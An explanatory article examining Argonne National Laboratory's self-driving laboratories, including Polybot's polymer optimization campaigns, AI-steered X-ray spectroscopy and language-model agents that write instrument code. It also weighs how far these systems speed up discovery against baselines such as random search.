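# Argonne's self-driving laboratories and AI-directed experiments

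## What Argonne has automated, and what it claims

Argonne National Laboratory is a US Department of Energy research laboratory in Lemont, Illinois, near Chicago. It does its own research and also runs user facilities, where scientists from universities and companies use shared instruments for experiments they could not do at their own institutions. At two of these facilities, software now makes some of the experimental decisions. The Center for Nanoscale Materials, one of five nanoscience centers the department supports, houses Polybot, a robotic laboratory that makes and tests materials. The Advanced Photon Source is a ring-shaped accelerator that supplies intense X-rays to dozens of experimental stations, or beamlines, each with its own optics, motors and detectors. More than 5,000 researchers use the facility every year, according to *Argonne's self-driving lab accelerates the discovery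 process for materials with multiple applications*.

Polybot is a self-driving laboratory where robots do the experiments and software uses each result to choose the next one. The center's team uses it mainly for electronic polymers, which are plastics that conduct electricity. Argonne National Laboratory's *Polybot* lists the hardware: a station that mixes solutions, spreads them into thin films with a blade and heats them; a separate robot for chemical synthesis; and instruments that photograph the films and measure their electrical, optical and mechanical properties. A robot arm on wheels carries samples between stations. At the Advanced Photon Source, users usually bring samples with them, so the software instead decides where to point the beam or which instrument settings to try.

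Argonne also has newer robotic laboratories under the name RAPID. Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery* describes one that makes and tests filtering membranes and another that looks for peptides to kill drug-resistant microbes. Researchers first test the robots' commands in a prototyping room, using water or other harmless liquids.

### The closed loop

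People do a good deal of work before any robot moves. They choose the material, the property they want to improve and the range over which each setting may vary. A series of experiments with a fixed goal and a set range of conditions is a campaign. For a polymer device on Polybot, one turn of the loop goes roughly as follows:

1. The software picks a recipe for the polymer solution, and a speed and temperature for printing it.
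2. The robots prepare the solution and print it as a very thin film.
3. They harden the film for a chosen time, and instruments check its thickness and uniformity.
4. The system stacks several layers, adds electrodes and measures the electrical performance of the finished device.
5. The software records and analyzes the data.
6. It adds the new result to its model of how recipes relate to performance, and picks the next recipe.

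*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a similar cycle for self-driving laboratories in general, with an added step between choosing an experiment and running it, in which software translates the choice into a protocol the machines can execute. The model update closes the loop by letting results affect the next experiment.

The choice of recipe matters because nobody can try them all. Argonne National Laboratory's *Self-driving lab transforms materials discovery* reports nearly a million possible processing combinations for one kind of polymer film. Testing them all at a hundred films a day would take about 27 years.

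### How Bayesian optimization picks an experiment

Bayesian optimization picks the next experiment using a statistical model's predictions and their uncertainty. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown result at each setting as normally distributed and assumes that similar settings give similar results. Once there are some measurements, the model gives a mean μ for any untried setting, which is the predicted result, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty in that prediction. σ is small near a measured setting and large far from all of them.

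The software then needs a rule for turning μ and σ into a choice. A common one is expected improvement. Let f* be the best result so far. If a new experiment gives a result f above f*, the improvement is f − f*; if it gives anything lower, the improvement is zero. Averaging over all the results that the model considers possible gives

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. That area is the model's probability that the new result will beat the old record. The first term favors settings with a high predicted value, and the second favors settings where the model's prediction is uncertain.

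Suppose the best film so far scores 100, and the software is weighing two candidates.

| Candidate | μ | σ | z | Φ(z) | φ(z) | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.994 | 0.018 | 5.0 |
| B | 98 | 20 | −0.1 | 0.460 | 0.397 | 7.0 |

Candidate A is almost certain to set a new record, by about five points, while candidate B will more likely than not fall short. But the model's prediction for B is so uncertain that a score of 118 is only one standard deviation above it. The method tries B because the chance of a large gain outweighs the likely small loss. If B's uncertainty were below about 15, the method would try A instead. If B is tested and scores 90, the uncertainty around it falls sharply, and the method will probably try A next.

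Polybot's software includes Gaussian-process regression and a form of Monte Carlo tree search, developed by the center, that explores branching sequences of choices. People decide what f measures, and these methods don't test whether that score is worth improving. If an instrument gives a wrong reading, the formula will use it like any other.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Machines called "autonomous" vary widely in how much they decide for themselves. At the low end, a robot follows a script. Polybot's wheeled arm can take a film from the coating station to a microscope because someone programmed the trip. It can do this all night with no one in the room, but nothing the microscope records will change where the arm goes next.

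An optimization algorithm responds to results within limits that people have set. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence*, observe that such systems generally work from a task, constraints and criteria for success that someone has already specified. An optimizer may find a coating speed that no chemist would have guessed, but it cannot determine that conductivity was the wrong property to optimize.

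A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a request made in ordinary words by calling software tools and reading what they return. The program around the model, called the harness, sends it the request and a list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to use, and the harness runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or a person steps in. The harness can also make the agent wait for an operator's approval, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on agents already in use at the Advanced Photon Source and recommend giving an agent a few high-level tools. To take an image, for example, the agent should call one tool with the locations and step sizes, and ordinary code inside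 that tool should control the motors, shutters and detector.

Optimizers and agents can fail in different ways. An optimizer chooses numbers within limits that people set, so the worst it can ordinarily do is waste a sample. An agent can call any tool it has access to, in any order, and may have misread the request. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) also warns against treating the two as the same, since Bayesian optimization alone does not make a system a language-model agent.

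Agents and Bayesian optimization do combine well. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), which comes from Toronto rather than Argonne, an agent sets up a Bayesian optimization campaign, leaves the repetitive cycles to conventional software, and takes over again only when something needs interpreting. During one physical campaign, the agent spotted and corrected a measurement failure partway through. The run then reduced a droplet's contact angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, still slightly above the target of 65° ± 1°.

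Several papers propose scales of autonomy, but they disagree about where a laboratory like Polybot belongs. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) defines "closed-loop bounded autonomy" as a level at which a system selects and runs experiments inside a predefined safe domain. Polybot fits that description. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) reserves "self-driving laboratory" for a system that also forms the hypothesis, and rejects that degree of independence as too risky for national facilities with many users. According to *Molecular LLM Agents*, requiring someone to approve each routine physical step lowers a system's autonomy, but having a person watch who can stop it need not.

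### The public claims

The boldest statement about Polybot comes from Jie Xu, who holds a joint appointment at Argonne and the University of Chicago. In Argonne's release on polymer films, Xu said that the laboratory "operates on its own", with AI making the decisions and a robot carrying them out. As a description of the experimental loop, this can be checked by looking at how often people stepped in during a campaign and what they changed. The claim would be much larger if it included choosing the goals, but the release gives no reason to read it that way. Argonne is a little more careful on its Polybot page, where it promises "little to no human intervention".

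Henry Chan, an Argonne scientist who works on Polybot with Xu, has given a different account. *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, an article by Dailing that the University of Chicago's engineering school published on December 18, 2025, describes a new way of running the laboratory. An "AI advisor" analyzes the data as they come in and tracks the campaign's progress. When performance drops, it prompts the researchers, who decide whether to switch strategy or narrow the range of conditions. Chan called this "a cooperative approach where humans can play a role" and contrasted it with AI that improves itself. In the same article, Xu said that AI "falters at decision-making when there are few data points to guide it". Expensive experiments usually start with few data points, so this seriously qualifies Xu's earlier phrase "operates on its own".

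Both accounts can be true, because a robot may run a hundred cycles unaided and still need a person to notice that they aren't making progress. Polybot's optimization campaigns show which part of the work contributed more.

Argonne's feature on the RAPID laboratories puts the potential acceleration of discovery at tens to hundreds of times, but says the whole system is "not yet" working faster than a human scientist. Ilke Arslan, who co-leads the program, says the present advantage is that the robot does not need to sleep. Argonne's *Autonomous Discovery* lists "Automate the scientist" among the program's goals, but the accompanying explanation concerns mobile, human-like robots in laboratory spaces. Ian Foster, the other co-leader, does not expect scientists to leave the loop.

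### Agents that run simulations

On August 6, 2026, Argonne published *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials*, announcing a system of agents that "performs complex simulations from start to finish". The agents run these simulations on computers and do not mix solutions, move robots or measure samples.

The announcement matches a system described the previous December in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025), which Chan co-wrote. The system automates molecular dynamics, a method that calculates how atoms move under the forces between them. A user types a request, and an administrator agent divides the work among specialist agents. One builds the crystal structure. Another finds a suitable interatomic potential, the formula for the forces, searching the web if necessary. Others write the input file,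 send the job to a computing cluster and analyze the output. If the simulation crashes, a reviewer agent reads the error log and helps repair the input, and the system tries again. If the repair fails, the user can give guidance.

Estimating a melting point is an example of how much routine work the agents handle. They build a block of crystal, hold the top half still and melt the bottom half at high temperature. An image shows whether the block is now half solid and half liquid. If it is not, they rerun that stage hotter or for longer. Once it is, they heat the block from room temperature until all of it has melted.

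Vriza and colleagues found strong agreement between the agents' results and those of a human expert across several metals and alloys. But the expert started from the crystal structure and potential files that the agents had chosen, and the paper identifies the choice of potential as the largest influence on the answer. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the agents can carry out the procedure correctly, but weak evidence that they choose the potential well. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI agents assisted end-to-end materials simulations* presents the benefit as helping novices use tools that used to need an expert, but novices are also the users least able to notice a poor choice of potential.

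### The federal programs

Argonne makes these claims while the US government wants more self-driving laboratories. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a White House executive order of November 24, 2025, directed the Department of Energy to build a national platform joining AI, supercomputers and scientific data. It also gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days, until late July 2026, to review which federal laboratories have robots capable of "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing".

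Argonne's largest role in the mission is in AI models. It leads the Transformational AI Models Consortium and is a partner in the American Science Cloud, the computing platform led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Argonne's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* also lists two robotics efforts. One trains a robot assistant on records of how human scientists work, and the other connects computer-designed proteins to automated laboratory tests. A later round of awards, described in Argonne's *Argonne to Lead AI Research Projects*, requires the teams to evaluate whether their methods speed up discovery.

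PoLARIS, a polymer laboratory that researchers will operate remotely, has a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation. Polybot and the Advanced Photon Source are two of its five sites; the other three are at the University of Chicago. Dailing's *Remotely operated, robotic lab receives $20 million National Science Foundation grant* gives a planned capacity of 100 to 300 experiments a day. The team expects to run its first end-to-end autonomous experiments within 18 months and to admit outside users by the end of the second year. Yuxin Chen, one of the project's leaders, wants the lab's AI to plan whole campaigns, sometimes running an experiment only because it sets up a decisive one later. Basic expected improvement cannot do that because it scores each experiment only on its immediate result.

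The Department of Energy chose four robotics projects on October 8, 2026, and described them in *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026). Oak Ridge will connect robots and instruments across laboratories, and SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California will work on X-ray and electron facilities. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York will study when robotic autonomy is reliable, judging a robot by whether it completed the motion and whether the scientific outcome meets the experiment's requirements. Argonne leads MAESTRO, which will build reusable robot skills and software agents to coordinate them. Its researchers plan to test whether the skills improve with use and carry over from one instrument to another, first in a shared sandbox and then in working laboratories.

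## Polybot's optimization campaigns

Three 2025 studies describe Polybot running closed-loop experiments on electronic polymers. In each, it reached a good result after testing a small fraction of the possible conditions. It is harder to tell how much the software's choices contributed, because a robot picking recipes at random would also find better ones over time.

### The conducting-film campaign

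In *Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked with PEDOT:PSS, a commercial blend of a conducting polymer (PEDOT) and an insulating one (PSS). A film's conductivity depends heavily on how it is made, and a bad recipe leaves holes or bare patches. The team wanted films with high conductivity and few defects.

Polybot could vary seven settings. Two were the choice and amount of additives in the solution. The additives, DMSO and ethylene glycol, help the PEDOT-rich regions connect. Two more were the speed and temperature at which a blade spread the solution. The other three controlled a solvent rinse that can wash out some of the PSS: which of eight solvents to use, and the speed and temperature at which the blade dragged it across the film. The researchers based the limits and step sizes on earlier PEDOT:PSS studies and on what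 the hardware could do, which left 933,120 possible combinations.

Polybot needs about 15 minutes to make and measure a film. It stirs the additives into the polymer solution for a minute, drops the mixture onto a two-centimeter square of silicon wafer and draws the blade across, 50 micrometers above the surface. The film dries and spends a minute on a hot plate at 130 °C while the robot washes the blade. The film then returns to the coater for its rinse and to the hot plate for another minute. A camera photographs the film from above, and software uses the colors to estimate how much of the wafer the film covers.

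To measure conductivity, a probe with four contacts in a row passes a current I through the film and records the voltage V, at eight places. The conductivity at each place is

σ = 1 / (4.53 × 0.925 × t × V/I)

where t is the film's thickness and 0.925 is a correction factor. An optical instrument measures thickness at four places, and the software interpolates between them. Errors here matter: a thickness reading 10% too low makes the film look 11% more conductive. The software discards outliers among the eight values and averages the rest.

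The same recipe does not always give the same film, so Polybot made each film two to four times. Two statistical tests helped determine how many trials it needed. The Shapiro–Wilk test checks whether a set of values could plausibly have come from a bell curve, and the team set its significance level at 0.03. A two-sample t-test, set at 0.005, checks whether two sets of values differ by more than their scatter would explain. At that level, two films with the same true conductivity would fail only about once in 200 comparisons, but the standard is lenient enough that fairly large differences can also pass.

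The optimizer learned only from the two trials that did best on these tests. This keeps data from botched films out of the model, but it may also hide how much a recipe's results vary between attempts, which a manufacturer would want to know.

### How Polybot chose the next film

The campaign began with 30 recipes chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal slices and spreads the samples across them. Two models were then trained on the results. A Gaussian process predicted conductivity from all seven settings, and a simpler density model predicted coverage from the three that seemed to matter most: DMSO concentration, blade temperature and blade speed.

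The software then ranked every untested recipe by its expected improvement in conductivity. Polybot worked down the list, accepting each recipe with a probability proportional to its predicted coverage, but never below 0.1 or above 0.9. The first recipe it accepted became the next experiment. Wang and colleagues used this method instead of always taking the top recipe, as ordinary Bayesian optimization does, because that search can get stuck around a local peak and the ranking doesn't account for coverage.

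Suppose recipe A is first on the list with a predicted coverage of 30%, and recipe B is second with 95%. If the acceptance probability equals the coverage, within those limits, Polybot accepts A with probability 0.3. If it rejects A, it accepts B with probability 0.9, the upper limit. B's overall chance is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, about twice A's. The remaining 0.07 is the chance that Polybot rejects both and moves on to the third recipe. If A's predicted coverage were 80%, Polybot would choose A 80% of the time and B 18%.

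The lower limit gives even a recipe with almost no predicted coverage a one-in-ten chance of being tried when it is considered. This is a useful precaution because the coverage model had been trained on only 30 recipes and could be wrong.

Polybot ran 45 of these iterations, for a total of 75 recipes, or about one in every 12,000 possible recipes. The team had decided to stop after two weeks, or earlier if conductivity reached a reasonable level and then stopped improving.

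People also had to supply the loop with cleaned wafers and stock solutions. The storage plate holds only 60 wafers, and the campaign needed between 150 and 300, with two to four films per recipe. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) lists manual interventions among the things such studies should report. The main text of the Polybot paper gives no count of them. Xu's statement that Polybot runs on its own fits the team's description of the loop, but readers cannot check how often somebody stepped in.

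### Scaling up the recipe

The best-known number from this campaign is an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimeter, among the highest for PEDOT:PSS, but Polybot's robots did not make the film that reached it.

After the campaign, the researchers identified three top recipes from the Pareto front, the set of recipes that no other recipe beats on both conductivity and coverage. They chose to scale up one that used 5% ethylene glycol by volume and no DMSO, coated at 1 mm per second and 90 °C. They coated 100 square centimeters of glass, 25 times the area of Polybot's wafers, and then did the solvent rinse two more times to remove more PSS. The finished film had full coverage and an average conductivity of over 4,500 S/cm.

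Polybot's seven settings did not include the number of rinses, so the optimizer could not have discovered that two more would help. Wang and colleagues took the extra rinses from earlier research. Their main text doesn't give the large film's conductivity after a single rinse, so the optimizer's contribution to the 4,500 figure is unknown.

Polybot's data also linked DMSO to poor coverage and low conductivity. To check this, the researchers used the larger equipment to coat a film from a solution with 2% DMSO, and the film was full of defects. This suggests that the pattern holds outside the robot's own setup, although one film is a small test.

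Wang and colleagues say the conductivity itself "may not be groundbreaking" and put more weight on how efficiently Polybot found the recipe. Supporting that claim about speed requires a comparison with a slower method.

### The AI advisor campaign

The second study, *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025), came out as a preprint in April and appeared in *Nature Chemical Engineering* in December. It concerns polymers that conduct both electrons and ions, which could be useful in wearable electronics and energy storage. Polybot made each sample into a transistor and measured a figure of merit, the mobility of the charges multiplied by the amount of charge a given volume of material can store.

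The settings included solution concentration, deposition temperature and speed, and substrate features, with 4,320 possible combinations. The team started with 21 samples and then let the optimizer choose the settings for later trials. The gains had stalled after 12 of those trials.

The AI advisor tracks progress and compares how well different models are doing. Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* describes two occasions when the advisor affected the campaign. The advisor flagged the diminishing returns and suggested another model, which the scientists adopted. It also identified deposition speed as the largest contributor to better performance, and the scientists widened the range of speeds. Performance improved after both changes. After 64 trials, the best sample had reached 1,275 F cm⁻¹ V⁻¹ s⁻¹.

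The change of range is the more revealing of the two because the optimizer could not have made it. The advisor could flag speed as important, but a person had to decide that the original limits were too narrow. Chan told Dailing that information flows mostly from the advisor to the humans, who then take "optional actions". The team would like the AI to learn from those actions in future.

The result is 150% above a spin-coated film, which is made by spinning a wafer to spread the solution, but only 50% above the best of the 21 starting samples. These percentages imply scores of about 510 for the spin-coated film and 850 for the best starting sample, so more than two-fifths of the gain over spin coating came before the optimizer had chosen anything.

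Dailing says the comparison is with the "previous cutting-edge technique", but the spin-coated baseline was a single recipe, while the winning sample was the best of 64. A fairer test would have included 64 spin-coating attempts as well. The starting samples are a better baseline for judging the AI, because Polybot made them with the same equipment. Even then, some of the 50% improvement might have come from making more samples.

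The team also used X-rays, lasers and electrical measurements to study ten representative samples. They found that samples with thinner fibers and wider spacing between the polymer's layers performed better, and that the material can crystallize in two structures. Polybot supplied the range of samples needed for this comparison, and the scientists interpreted the differences.

### Polymers made to match a color

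In the two campaigns above, Polybot varied how it processed a material. The third study, *Autonomous Synthesis and Inverse Design of Electronic Polymers* (2025), used Polybot to make new electrochromic polymers, which change color under a small voltage and could be used in smart windows.

The researchers first used large language models to collect recipes and color data from published papers. They mapped the known colors and picked two targets, a green and an orange, in areas with few or no published recipes. A machine-learning model predicted the color that each mixture of three building blocks would give. Polybot then made polymers, measured their colors and adjusted the proportions in steps of 5%.

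The synthesis needed different machines from the film work. *A Self-driving Laboratory for Precise and Efficient Inverse Design of Functional Polymers*, from RPL, an Argonne laboratory automation group, lists a Chemspeed synthesis platform, a Tecan liquid handler and a UR5e robot arm.

Polybot found close matches within 72 hours, which includes suggesting, making and checking the polymers but not building the database beforehand. Argonne National Laboratory's *Inverse design* reports that this took a few dozen experiments, out of more than a thousand possible compositions.

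Success is easier to judge against a color target than against a record, because anyone can measure how far the polymer is from the requested color. But reaching the target doesn't show that the optimizer was faster than another method would have been. The literature data and the color model may have put Polybot close to the target before its first experiment, in which case they would account for much of its success.

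In *Inverse design of conjugated polymers*, a 2026 conference abstract, Xu describes this work as optimization within a "large but bounded" space. For Xu, discovery means asking which new building blocks should exist at all. The team has developed a separate generative model for that, trained on about 600,000 simulated molecules. By Xu's definition, the 72-hour result is optimization, like the other two campaigns.

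### Would random search have done as well?

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, explain what it takes to show that an optimizer saves experiments. A laboratory has to run two campaigns, one with the optimizer and one with a reference method such as random sampling. It can then calculate the acceleration factor,

AF = n_ref / n_AL

where n_AL is the number of experiments the optimizer needed to reach a certain performance, and n_ref is the number the reference method needed. An AF of 6 means that the reference method took six times as many.

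A review of 111 studies of self-driving laboratories found that only 40% reported any direct effort at benchmarking. The review cites the Polybot film campaign but doesn't include it in the table of acceleration factors. Dai and colleagues report no random-search run in the main text of the film paper, and they compare only two kinds of model within their campaign, a Gaussian process and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

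Random search is a stronger competitor than the size of these search spaces suggests. Adesiji and colleagues give a formula for how well it typically does. If F is the fraction of all conditions that perform no better than a given level, then after n random experiments the best result has an even chance of being above the level where

Fⁿ = 1/2.

If measurements were free of noise, a random search of 75 recipes, the number in the film campaign, would have had an even chance of finding one in the top 0.9%. For the advisor campaign, the same calculation gives the top 3.2% after 21 samples and the top 1.1% after 64. The best result would probably have kept improving with more samples even without AI.

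Whether the top 1% is good enough depends on the material. If conductivity changes gradually from one recipe to the next, thousands of recipes may be nearly as good as the best. *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes* describes such a case. In simulations, the optimizer got within 1.5% of the best conductivity about six times faster than random sampling, but for the same number of experiments, its best electrolyte was never more than 5% better than the best from random sampling. The thin-film laboratory in *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* is at the other extreme. In a noise-free simulation, fewer than 100 optimized samples beat 10,000 random ones, though adding realistic noise reduced the advantage.

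Bayesian optimization still probably helped Polybot. In *RECOB*, Xie, Wan and Chen (2026) compared ten methods on 14 problems built from real chemistry and materials data, including the conductivity of a polymer and carbon-nanotube composite. None of the data came from Polybot. Each method ran 20 times per problem, with 110 evaluations per run, and all methods started from the same ten points. They scored each run by the gap between its best result and the best that any method found, as a fraction of the full range of results.

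| Method | Average rank out of 10 | Average final shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| HEBO, an advanced Bayesian optimizer | 1.7 | 6% |
| Gaussian process with a form of expected improvement (two versions) | 4.0 and 4.3 | 7–8% |
| Random forest with expected improvement | 4.4 | 8% |
| Gryffin, another Bayesian optimizer | 8.4 | 18% |
| Random search | 9.3 | 20% |

Random search came last, and a method close to Polybot's did much better. But Gryffin, which also uses Bayesian optimization, barely beat random search, so Bayesian optimization doesn't guarantee a good result. The Gaussian process and the random forest performed similarly, so there is little reason to expect a large gain from switching between them, though individual problems can differ. The tests used models fitted to past experiments and left out experimental noise, and Xie and colleagues say that such tests cannot replace laboratory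 tests.

Human experts would be a more realistic baseline than random search, because chemists don't choose recipes at random, but none of the Polybot studies includes such a comparison. Adesiji and colleagues describe one between 50 expert chemists and 50 runs of an optimizer, using data from a chemical reaction. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the optimizer was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This fits Xu's view that AI struggles when data are scarce, but it also suggests that this stage can be short.

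Another gap is that the film paper's main text reports only one campaign. Polybot made two to four films per recipe, but these repeats show only whether a recipe works again, not whether the search would succeed again. Because the selection rule involves chance, a second campaign from the same 30 recipes would probably take a different path, and it might end at a similar conductivity or a noticeably worse one. The closest physical test of this is on a much simpler task. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes running the same Bayesian optimizer on three color-mixing targets, and the three campaigns ended at different accuracies.

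Neither the film paper nor the advisor paper reports a replication by another laboratory. Wang and colleagues have put their data online, and team member Aikaterini Vriza told Argonne National Laboratory that the team hopes others will test and improve the method. Outsiders can use the data to check the analysis or simulate other search strategies, but they would have to make the films to replicate the result.

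Acceleration factors from other laboratories can't fill the gap either. The median in Adesiji and colleagues' review is 6, but the values range from 1.3 to 100. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) warn that optimization rates from different studies don't necessarily show which laboratory is more capable, because every search space has its own difficulties.

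Some of Polybot's speed comes from automation rather than from its optimizer. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* points out that a robotic laboratory may need as many experiments as a manual campaign and still finish much sooner, because it can run unattended. Polybot can make about 100 films a day whether the recipes are chosen by an algorithm, by a chemist or at random.

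With that capacity, Polybot could also run the missing comparison fairly quickly. The film campaign's 30 starting recipes already cover the search space without guidance from results. Another 45 random recipes would match the optimizer's budget. At two to four films per recipe and 15 minutes per film, they would take about one to two days.

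## Tests of AI steering and language-model agents

Polybot's campaigns did not include a comparison with a simpler way of choosing experiments. Researchers at the Advanced Photon Source have made such a comparison for an X-ray method that uses Bayesian optimization and no language model. Argonne announced the method in March 2026. Nanowerk's reprint of the release, *AI makes X-ray spectroscopy five times faster* (2026), gives the main claim in its title.

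### Choosing which X-ray energies to measure

The technique is X-ray absorption near-edge structure spectroscopy, or XANES. Researchers vary the energy of the X-rays they send into a sample and record how much it absorbs at each energy. Absorption jumps once the X-rays carry enough energy to eject an inner electron from atoms of a particular element. The position of this jump, which is called the absorption edge, and the small peaks around it depend on the element's chemical state, so a series of spectra can show how that state changes as a battery discharges.

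*Demonstration of an AI-driven workflow for dynamic x-ray spectroscopy* (Du, Wolfman and colleagues, 2025) describes software that picks the x-ray energies to measure during the scan. Normally a person sets them in advance, with wide steps where the curve should be smooth and narrow ones near the absorption edge. A wide step in the wrong place can miss a small peak.

The software takes 10 or 20 measurements at random energies and fits a Gaussian process to them. From then on its aim differs from Polybot's. Polybot was looking for the highest conductivity, whereas a spectroscopist needs the shape of the whole curve, so expected improvement would be the wrong rule. The software scores each energy x with

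a(x) = w(x) × σ(x) × max(g(x) + r(x), 0.03)

and measures wherever the score is highest. As before, σ is the model's uncertainty. The term g is large where the estimated curve is steep or bends sharply. The term r is large where the curve doesn't fit a mixture of two reference spectra, usually from the start and end of the chemical change. The weight w lowers the score in the flat region below the edge and can raise it just above the edge.

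Suppose w is 1 at two energies, one on a flat stretch and one on an edge. On the flat stretch, σ is 0.2 and g + r is only 0.01, so the minimum of 0.03 applies and the score is 0.006. On the edge, σ is 0.05 and g + r is 0.4, so the score is 0.02. The software measures on the edge, even though it is less uncertain there. Once σ on the edge falls below 0.015, the flat stretch scores higher. Multiplying by σ keeps the software from measuring the same steep spot repeatedly, and the minimum keeps it from ignoring flat stretches that might contain a peak.

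A scan ends when it reaches a set number of measurements, or earlier if the largest remaining uncertainty drops below a threshold. This check also gives less weight to the region below the edge.

### What "five times faster" means

Most of the tests used spectra from earlier experiments. The software selected one energy at a time, and the researchers supplied the measurement at that energy from the existing data. One spectrum came from a superconductor originally measured at 218 energies. The table shows how many measurements each method needed to reduce the typical error to 0.005, on a scale where the jump at the edge is 1 unit high.

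| Method | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 34 |
| Same method without the weight w | 38 |
| Bayesian optimization using uncertainty alone | about 46 |
| Evenly spread energies | about 65 |

The full method needed less than a sixth of the original 218 measurements, but a scan at evenly spaced energies, without AI, needed less than a third. Much of the saving therefore came from accepting a sparser scan, and the AI steering roughly halved the number of measurements again.

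Steering helped much more with a platinum catalyst, whose spectrum has a tall, narrow peak. The full method reached the same accuracy after about 40 measurements. Sampling at evenly spaced energies and the uncertainty-only method both still had errors above 0.05 after 70 measurements, mainly because they had not captured the peak.

The figure of 34 measurements is also slightly optimistic. The error fell below 0.005 at that point, but only someone who already has the full spectrum can know that. The software's own stopping rule ended the scan after 50 measurements, still under a quarter of the original number.

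The live test took place at beamline 25-ID-C, where the software steered eight scans of a battery electrode as it discharged. Each scan covered 60 energies and took 180 seconds on average. The team estimated that a conventional scan of the same range would take 775 seconds, or 4.3 times as long, based on reference scans that took 620 seconds over a narrower range. The new method used less than an eighth as many measurements, but it saved proportionally less time because the software needed time to compute and the optics had to move farther between energies. The "five times" probably comes from another figure in the release, a cut of up to 80% in the number of measurements.

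The evidence of accuracy comes from tests on the earlier data, since the live test is evidence only of speed. One of these earlier tests used 128 spectra of a battery material changing phase. With 40 measurements per spectrum instead of 141, it gave the progress of the phase change to within one percentage point.

Shelly Kelly, an Argonne physicist and co-author, said in the release that the system is making "decisions a human used to make". The system does choose where to measure next, but people still supplied the reference spectra and sometimes adjusted the model by hand. For the material changing phase, they set the distance over which the Gaussian process treats values as similar, because ten random measurements could miss a small peak and skew the model. According to the release, the AI can also tell researchers when to move on. In the paper, Du and colleagues leave using the AI to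 end a whole experiment to future work.

Argonne had earlier used an AI method called FaST to steer scanning microscopes. A neural network, trained beforehand, predicted how much a measurement at each spot would improve the reconstructed image, and the microscope next measured the spots with the largest predicted improvement. Du and colleagues preferred Bayesian optimization partly because it is unclear how well a trained network works on unfamiliar samples.

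### Agents that write instrument code

Language-model agents handle less narrowly defined tasks, starting with interpreting what the user wants. An earlier Argonne assistant, CALMS, mostly helped people plan experiments. When it could search facility documents, it gave relevant and truthful answers to all 14 test questions, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI agents assist scientists at facilities*.

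In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job* (preprint August 2025; *npj Computational Materials*, 2026), Vriza, Prince and colleagues tested agents that write and run instrument code. One agent writes a Python script, another reviews it, and a third reads images. An administrator agent interacts with the user and runs the script. The team tried four language models in these roles.

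Some of the tests took place at the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe, a beamline that focuses X-rays to a very small spot and moves it across a sample. The agents had three tasks:

- **Simple scan:** scan an area of 100 by 100 micrometers with a given step size and exposure time. The agents had to choose the right function and motors and work out the start and end positions.
- **One particle:** find a bright dot in an image and move the beam there.
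- **Two images:** find a particle that is bright in a diffraction image and also stands apart from its neighbors in a fluorescence image, then move the beam there. All particles show up in fluorescence, but only some diffract at a given angle.

People could then correct the agents. A background agent decided which corrections were worth keeping and stored them as text in a database. When a similar task came up, the software retrieved the correction and added it to the language model's instructions, without changing the model.

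The supplement by Vriza and colleagues gives a score for every trial. These are the averages over four trials, in percent, before and after correction. The team did not correct o3, which already had full marks.

| Model | Simple scan | One particle | Two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33 → 100 | 63 → 88 | 0 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 67 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50 → 75 |
| Claude 3.5 | 42 → 83 | 50 → 63 | 25 → 25 |
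| o3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The scores include partial credit, so a model can earn points on a task it never completes. GPT-4o scored 50% on the two-image task because it called the right function, but it sent the beam to the wrong place all four times. Claude 3.5 found the right particle twice but used a command that moves the beam by a given distance instead of to a given position. Only o3 completed this task before correction.

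The scoring was also inconsistent. On the simple scan, Claude 3.5 got 33% for choosing the wrong motors before correction and 67% for the same mistake afterward, so some of its apparent improvement came from the scoring.

### From a vial to a finished film

The other tests used a robot arm with a film-coating station. The researchers gave the agents only basic commands and a map of the vials and substrates (the plates that films go on), and withheld the ready-made routines that people normally use. The agents had to move a vial to a clamp, move a substrate to the coating station, and make a complete polymer film. Making the film took 25 steps, including reading the paper about Polybot's PEDOT:PSS campaign to find the recipe. The agents correctly extracted the coating temperature and speed, and asked for a person's approval before running their code.

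Here the score is the share of steps that the code would complete before an error stopped it.

| Model | Move a vial | Move a substrate | Make a film |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75 → 100 | 58 → 100 | 24 → 64 |
| GPT-4o | 100 → 100 | 78 → 100 | 33 → 100 |
| Claude 3.5 | 50 → 100 | 70 → 100 | 35 → 100 |
| o3 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 68 → 100 |

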